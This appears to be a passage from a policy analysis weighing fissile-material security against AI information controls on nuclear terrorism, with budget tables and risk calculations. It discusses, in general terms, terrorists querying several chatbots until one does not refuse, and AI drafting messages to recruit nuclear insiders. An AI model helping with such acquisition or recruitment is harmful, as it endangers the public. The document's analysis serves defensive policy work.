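Lackner and Kara conclude that the spread of open-weight models puts a disproportionate share of the responsibility on the people who protect nuclear sites. That seems right, because guards and locked storage rooms work equally well whether or not a thief's chatbot has safeguards.

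### Could AI weaken the material barrier itself?

The case for prioritizing fissile material security over AI information controls rests mostly on the claim that terrorists cannot make fissile material and struggle to steal it. AI could weaken that case by helping them do either.

The first part seems to hold for now. Allison and Herzog think AI could help states produce fissile material, particularly alongside 3D printing, which might let them make parts that export controls now block. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, but Allison and Herzog reply that AI is so widely used that most states will already have people who know how to work with it. Even if they are right, a terrorist group would still need a supply of uranium, an industrial plant and enough time to run it without being caught,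 none of which AI advice provides.

AI is more likely to affect terrorism indirectly. Each new country that produces HEU or plutonium has to guard it, and a country with a secret programme cannot ask foreign experts for help with security. If AI made such programmes more common, terrorists would have more places to steal from, and some would probably be badly protected.

Theft is the more immediate concern. Lackner and Kara think an attack on the highest-risk sites would probably still require physical access, even with AI's help, so a large part of the barrier would remain. AI's most worrying contribution may be helping to recruit insiders, who have played a part in past thefts. Lackner and Kara warn that a model could write convincing messages tailored to employees in key jobs.

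In Bunn's worked example, outsider theft succeeds 20 percent of the time and insider theft 30 percent. If AI raised those rates to 30 and 40 percent, the chance that an attempt yields enough material would rise from 20 to 25 percent, and the yearly probability of an attack from 3.4 to about 4.3 percent. The yearly probability would rise by the same amount if AI instead raised the chance of building a working device from 40 to 50 percent.

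More capable or freely available AI would make site security more valuable. Upgrades that halved both theft rates would lower the yearly probability of an attack by 1.1 percentage points without AI and by about 1.5 points with it, making them worth roughly 40 percent more. AI information controls would also gain value, but only against groups without a suitable open-weight model.

The calculation assumes that upgrades would still halve a thief's chance of success when the thief has AI help, which might not be true. A model that can compare public records on many sites could also point a group to the weakest one, in which case fixing most but not all of the weak sites would achieve little.

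Some defences should remain effective, though. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that after an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in 2014, Belgium expanded surveillance and required two or three people to be present in more situations. Such a rule works the same way whether a recruiter or a chatbot persuaded the insider.

### AI on the guards' side

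AI could also help defenders. NTI suggests using it to detect anomalies, monitor insider threats and predict security problems. The National Academies' webinar *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* covers other uses, such as testing a reactor's security on a digital replica before construction.

Material accounting seems a particularly good use of AI. Employees who steal a little at a time leave small discrepancies in the records, and software can check every measurement. But it needs records to work with, so a site that has never checked all its containers would still need measuring equipment.

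Monitoring employees is harder, because almost all of them are innocent. At a site with 2,000 staff and one malicious insider per decade, a system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of staff each year would flag 200 innocent people for every real threat. That is 20 people a year, which a site could probably investigate, so the problem is more manageable than for a chatbot with millions of users. But staff who feel constantly suspected may become less willing to report problems.

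Adding AI to a nuclear site also creates new weaknesses. Case Lackner and Zarka, in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, warn of cyber attacks and of vulnerabilities specific to AI systems. An intruder who can fool an anomaly detector might be harder to notice than one who has to get past a guard.

Defenders may adopt these tools slowly. Allison and Herzog observe that inspection agencies can take years to start using promising algorithms because they must first validate them and negotiate over sovereignty and commercial secrets. Attackers have no such procedures. But sites can buy AI tools already developed for other industries, so they do not always have to pay for the research. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much risk such tools remove per dollar, so their possible effect on the ranking justifies running trials but not shifting funding.

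### What nobody can undo

Removing HEU and releasing model weights are both hard to reverse, but removing HEU lowers the risk, while releasing weights may raise it. A developer that releases weights cannot take them back, even if a later test gives alarming results. Tse and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since a company can open a closed model at any time.

Removing fissile material has an advantage over guards and AI refusals when the future of AI is so uncertain, because removal is permanent. Guards have to keep up with better-equipped attackers, and a rival developer's open-weight model can suddenly make refusals nearly useless. Better advice alone would not let a terrorist build a nuclear weapon from uranium that has been diluted to low enrichment. But this advantage applies only to the material that governments remove.

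A change of policy can also stop disposal before it is complete. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy plans to halt its programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium, except where it has legal obligations to South Carolina, and to transfer some of the material to defence or industrial uses, so plutonium that was due for disposal will need guarding for longer.

The harm from releasing weights also depends on what is already available. A model that gives no more help than an earlier open model adds little risk, even though nobody can withdraw it. But Tse and colleagues point out that successive releases can each look harmless by this standard and still add up to a large increase in risk.

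A nuclear evaluation is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI recommends this approach for risky models. The framework's red lines, which would suspend a release, cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. They do not include nuclear weapons, so a developer could follow the framework and still publish a model's weights without testing how much it helps with nuclear weapons.

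## Where would the next dollar or hour of attention reduce the risk most?

In fiscal 2026, NNSA had $448.2 million for reactor conversion, material removal, security at foreign sites and smuggling detection, the four budget lines that do most to keep bomb material away from terrorists. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI. We assume, purely for illustration, that developers spend $10 million a year on nuclear AI controls beyond what they would spend on safeguards anyway. That would be enough for three companies to spend $3 million each.

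### The two prices side by side

Dividing each cost by the expected yearly loss gives its break-even risk reduction. The table assumes that an attack costs $4 trillion. The first row uses the expected loss of $117 billion a year that Bunn's model implies over a decade.

| Yearly probability of an attack | Expected yearly loss | Break-even cut, four NNSA lines ($448 million) | Break-even cut, nuclear AI controls ($10 million) |
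|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (Bunn) | $117 billion | 0.38% | 0.009% |
| 0.5% (Weinzierl) | $20 billion | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% (1 percent per decade) | $4 billion | 11% | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | $400 million | Impossible | 2.5% |
| One in a million | $4 million | Impossible | Impossible |

If the chance of nuclear terrorism is one in a million a year, eliminating it would be worth only $4 million a year, which is less than either purchase costs. The NNSA spending could be worth its cost only if the chance is above about 1 in 9,000 a year, and the AI controls only if it is above about 1 in 400,000. Someone whose estimate lies between those figures could consistently support the controls and oppose the NNSA spending, if nuclear terrorism were the only reason for either.

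The $448 million is both too broad and too narrow. It includes fuel for power reactor companies, protection against sabotage, and detectors that also look for dirty-bomb material. It leaves out what other countries pay their own guards and NNSA's budget for security at its own sites, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts at $1.25 billion for fiscal 2026. Adding NNSA's site security would raise the break-even cut to 1.4 percent on Bunn's numbers and 42 percent if the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent a year, though the United States would guard its warheads even without a terrorist threat.

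### What a low break-even point leaves out

To break even, the AI controls need to remove about 1/45 as much risk as the NNSA lines, but only because they cost about 1/45 as much. The calculation doesn't measure whether the controls work. If developers laid off half the people who run them, the break-even point would halve, even though the controls got worse as a result.

To rank AI controls and fissile material security, we need to know how much risk each removes. If the four NNSA lines together remove 10 percent of the risk, for example, AI controls would have to remove 0.22 percent to match them per dollar. Nobody has measured either figure, and even a good estimate would give the average risk reduction per dollar rather than the reduction from the next dollar.

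### Where would another $10 million a year do more?

Security upgrades in Russia cost nearly $10 million per building, or just under $1 million a year when spread over fifteen years at 5 percent interest. An extra $10 million a year would therefore pay for about ten buildings, or fewer after two decades of inflation. Suppose the world has 500 equally risky sites with one building each, thieves pick among them at random, and theft makes up 65 percent of the acquisition risk, as in Bunn's example. Halving the success rate of theft at ten sites would remove 0.65 percent of the total acquisition risk.

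Removal could do better because its effect lasts. At 5 percent interest, spending $10 million a year forever is equivalent to spending $200 million today. If emptying a site cost $10 million, which is another invented figure, $200 million would pay to empty twenty average sites and remove 2.6 percent of the risk.

Extra spending on AI controls reduces the total risk by the share that comes from models a developer can control, multiplied by the fraction of those models' help that the spending blocks. Both numbers count only help that terrorists couldn't get from an open-weight model anyway. The first $10 million might block half of this help at companies with no nuclear controls, but only another tenth at companies that already have good controls.

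The table shows how much of the risk would have to come from controllable models for AI controls to be the better purchase.

| Alternative use of the money | Risk it removes | Share needed if AI money blocks 50% | Share needed if AI money blocks another 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrading sites that thieves would ignore | 0% | Anything above 0% | Anything above 0% |
| Upgrading ten average sites | 0.65% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
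| Emptying twenty average sites | 2.6% | 5.2% | 26% |
| Upgrading ten weak sites that carry a tenth of all theft risk | 3.25% | 6.5% | 32.5% |

The ranking reverses under assumptions well within the range that informed people hold. If a model raised the chance of building a working device from 40 to 50 percent, and no open-weight model offered the same help, controllable models would account for 20 percent of the risk. First-time controls would then be more cost-effective than every alternative in the table, though adding to good controls would still be less cost-effective than removing material or securing the weak sites. But if open-weight models already gave nearly the same help, the share might be under 1 percent, and securing even ten average sites would be more cost-effective than first-time controls. Amazon's nuclear test was too coarse to show which case is closer to the truth.

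The probability of an attack does not affect this ranking, only whether any of the options is worth buying.

For a planner who controlled both budgets, spending the first few million dollars on AI controls looks worthwhile, mainly because the controls cost little and could matter a lot if models help terrorists build a nuclear device. After that, the money should probably go to securing fissile material, as long as there is a badly guarded site whose owner will accept help. There may well be no such site, since some of the worst security gaps are in places that NNSA cannot enter.

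### What an AI developer can buy

No single planner divides resources between AI controls and fissile material security. An AI developer that dropped its nuclear controls would spend the savings elsewhere in the company, not on securing a reactor in another country. Its choice is therefore between nuclear controls and other safeguards, such as those against biological or cyber attacks.

The developer also has to choose between improving its own controls and helping a competitor adopt them. Suppose five companies host equally capable models. Four block 95 percent of harmful nuclear questions and the fifth blocks none, so a group that tries all five always gets an answer. That remains true if the four careful companies raise their rate to 99 percent. If they instead help the fifth company reach 95 percent, all five will block a given question about 77 percent of the time, assuming that each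 model's mistakes are independent. If all five use the same indicators, they will tend to miss the same questions, and the figure will be closer to 95 percent.

The next hour of a nuclear specialist's time would probably reduce the risk more at a developer with no controls than at Anthropic. An equally capable open-weight model would cancel the benefit in either case.

### What Congress is choosing between

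Congress comes closest to choosing directly between material security and AI controls, because it funds NNSA's material programmes and its AI testing from the same account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation. According to Nikitin (2024), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the fiscal 2025 request already sought more money from this account for red teaming of AI systems.

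For fiscal 2027, NNSA wants to move money from nonproliferation to counterterrorism and emergency response. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Part of the account | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation programmes | 1,884.0 | 1,689.9 | −10% |
| The four material lines within them | 448.2 | 384.2 | −14% |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 531.5 | 685.6 | +29% |
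| Whole account, including pensions and adjustments | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 | +1% |

Only about a third of the $194 million cut to nonproliferation comes from the four material lines, so it is a smaller retreat from securing bomb material than the total suggests. Another $78 million comes from plutonium work, mainly because NNSA is moving operations at Los Alamos into the weapons budget and halting most of its disposal programme. Radiological security, which deals with the sources that a dirty bomb would use, loses $65 million. Small increases elsewhere offset some of these cuts. The Department of Energy attributes the cut in radiological security, like those in site security and smuggling detection, to extra 2026 money that it will spend in 2027.

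Nearly all of the increase, $152 million, is for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. That programme includes the experts who evaluate AI models, but it also pays for the teams that search for and disable nuclear devices, and for forensic work that traces where material came from. It would therefore be wrong to describe the shift as a move from guarding material to evaluating AI models. If AI evaluations received $10 million of the increase, that would be less than 7 percent of it.

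It is hard to judge whether the shift lowers the risk. Using Bunn's numbers, the $154 million increase for counterterrorism and incident response breaks even if it removes 0.13 percent of the risk. If the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent a year, the increase has to remove 3.9 percent of the risk, which would be difficult for search teams that might get no warning. But these teams can respond to material from any source, including countries that refuse NNSA's help.

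The shift continues a longer trend. According to Nikitin's figures, counterterrorism and incident response received $470 million in fiscal 2023, so the 2027 request would be a 46 percent increase. Over the same period, funding for material management and minimization, which covers conversion, removal and plutonium, would fall by 43 percent, from $464 million to $266 million, partly because of changes to plutonium disposal. The account as a whole has grown little. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016, updated 2025) puts it between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion in every year from fiscal 2018 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

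Congress has not yet approved the shift. The armed services committees of both chambers backed the requested $2.39 billion for the account, and the full House passed its defence policy bill by 216 votes to 212, with $32.76 billion for NNSA as a whole, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. But these bills only authorise spending, and separate appropriations bills provide the money. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the account $2.08 billion, 13 percent less than NNSA requested. The committee said it wanted to "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States" and concentrate on the work with the greatest effect on national security. Democrats on the committee objected that the bill would cut the account by 12 percent from its 2026 level and leave Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats.

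The argument about dependency has some merit. If a partner country takes over paying for its own guards and keeps up the standard, American taxpayers save money and the risk stays the same. In Russia, however, outside experts doubted that this had fully happened. A gradual handover with repeated inspections would be safer than a sudden cut, though it would save less.

For now, spending continues at roughly the 2026 level under a stopgap law that Congress enacted on September 2, which funds federal agencies until December 11, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The text before Congress extends the 2026 energy and water act, which funds NNSA. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy and water bill on November 12. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on November 23 that Congress had still not settled the 2027 appropriations.

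None of these sums is large next to the weapons budget. For 2027, NNSA asked for $7.06 billion more for warheads and their production than Congress provided in its regular 2026 appropriation. That increase alone would pay for the four material lines for almost sixteen years, so Congress could easily fund both material security and AI testing.

### What a private funder can add

The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding the field. It is unclear how much of its money other donors have replaced.

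When a large donor leaves, the next grant usually becomes more valuable because good projects have lost their funding. It may be no more valuable, though, if the donor left because the work was achieving little. A new funder would have to check which projects closed and whether anyone now does the same work.

Some private money now comes from the AI industry. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, mentions that AI labs have given grants to organisations that work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Frontier Model Forum also paid for the Vienna workshops on AI and nuclear security. Such grants are one of the few ways money from AI companies can reach people who work on nuclear material, although AI industry funders will naturally be most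 interested in questions about AI.

Private money can't replace NNSA's, because a foundation that gave $5 million a year would add only about 1 percent to NNSA's four budget lines for materials. A foundation can probably do more by paying for things governments avoid, such as outside criticism of their programmes or unofficial talks with countries that distrust American officials.

Advocacy may be less cost-effective than the amount of public money it shifts suggests. NNSA's request would cut the four material lines by $64 million a year. If a $1 million campaign raised the chance that Congress kept that money in place by 1.6 percentage points, it would on average shift as much public money in the first year as it cost. But Congress would otherwise spend the $64 million on something else, which might be just as useful. The campaign would also achieve little if NNSA is right that leftover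 funds will cover its priority work in 2027.

### Do nuclear scenarios crowd out likelier attacks?

A company's safety team or a congressional committee can study only a few threats properly, so attention has to be rationed as well as money. Brobst argues that AI labs have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected the attacks terrorists are most likely to carry out. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. The Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters, and some of its members have asked AI for help with bombs, though propaganda has been the group's most common use of AI so far. Police described the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

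Brobst worries most that AI will make ordinary attacks deadlier. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, and he attributes most of that difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. He wants AI labs to treat conventional attacks as similarly important to mass-destruction threats, hire experts on conventional attacks, work with the police to identify suspicious accounts, and strengthen refusals about conventional weapons.

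A rough calculation shows when he would be right about priorities. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 200,000 people, and AI controls on nuclear information would remove 1 percent of the risk of such an attack.

| Yearly probability of a nuclear attack | Expected deaths per year | Deaths prevented per year by a 1% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 6,800 | 68 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2 |
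| One in a million | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Now suppose that better controls on conventional weapons would keep one attack per decade as deadly as the Boston Marathon bombing rather than the Oklahoma City bombing. That would save about 16 lives a year. The conventional controls then save more lives unless the chance of a nuclear attack is above roughly 0.8 percent a year. Counting economic damage lowers that threshold to about 0.3 percent, because a nuclear attack would cause far more damage. Both reductions are invented, but the example shows that whether a much less likely threat deserves more attention depends on numbers that people dispute by several orders of magnitude.

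Brobst gives clearer evidence that terrorists use AI than that AI makes them more capable, because his article does not compare attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't. Controls would also be harder to apply. In one of his scenarios, militants capture a heavy machine gun and use AI to translate its manual. Many open-weight models and ordinary translation programs can do this, so having AI models refuse such requests would block little of that help while inconveniencing many soldiers, historians and translators.

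But GAO's test of four chatbots showed that the gap he describes is real. Early work on a neglected threat often achieves more than further work on a familiar one, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has made yet.

It is much less clear that attention to nuclear scenarios comes at the expense of conventional attacks. Nuclear weapons already have little place in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks. If a lab stopped all its nuclear work, it would free only a handful of specialists, few of whom would know much about conventional terrorism. Brobst himself calls the attention to mass-destruction threats "laudable" and asks for equal treatment of conventional attacks rather than a transfer of attention to them.

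AI doesn't seem to be crowding out material security in Congress either. The Congressional Research Service lists five hearings on NNSA's budget in April and May 2026. Members at all five asked about producing plutonium cores for warheads. The list mentions questions about cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff at only one hearing, and it doesn't mention any questions about terrorists' use of AI. The list covers only selected topics, but it suggests that warheads are the main competitor for legislators' time.

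An hour of a senior official's attention could be very valuable. Suppose a diplomatic effort costs $50,000 in staff time and has a 2 percent chance of persuading a government to fix a site that carries 1 percent of all theft risk. If the government pays for the upgrade and it halves the risk of theft there, the effort removes an expected 0.0065 percent of the total risk. Per dollar, that is twice the reduction from upgrading ten average sites. There are too few governments to persuade for anyone to repeat this two hundred times, but it is a reason to put such a site on the agenda before debating another few million dollars.

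### Do the two defences compete at all?

Material security and AI controls complement each other because each can stop a plot that the other misses, but this doesn't make either one more valuable. Suppose material security removes 10 percent of the risk and AI controls remove 2 percent. Together they remove 11.8 percent, slightly less than the sum, because material security already stops some of the plots that AI refusals would have stopped. At this scale, the overlap is so small that a government or company can evaluate each measure separately.

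AI information controls and fissile material security reinforce each other where AI helps with theft, since guards are worth more against more capable thieves. The account reviews that Brobst recommends could also catch a group early, when it may be asking about rifles and explosives but not yet about uranium. Because the developer looks at a user's whole record, it doesn't need to decide in advance which kind of attack to worry about.

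Another reply is that controls this cheap need no trade-off, which seems right about the money. The assumed $10 million is about 2 percent of the four material lines, and AI companies pay it, so cancelling it would not fund more guards at nuclear sites.

It is less convincing about experts' time. Suppose that the American weapons laboratories have 20 experts who understand improvised nuclear devices well enough to judge a model's answers, and that testing one model takes three of them two months. Testing ten new models a year would then take a quarter of the group's time. The experts would have less time for their other work on terrorist bombs, and a bigger budget could not quickly make up the loss, because new staff need security clearances and years of training.
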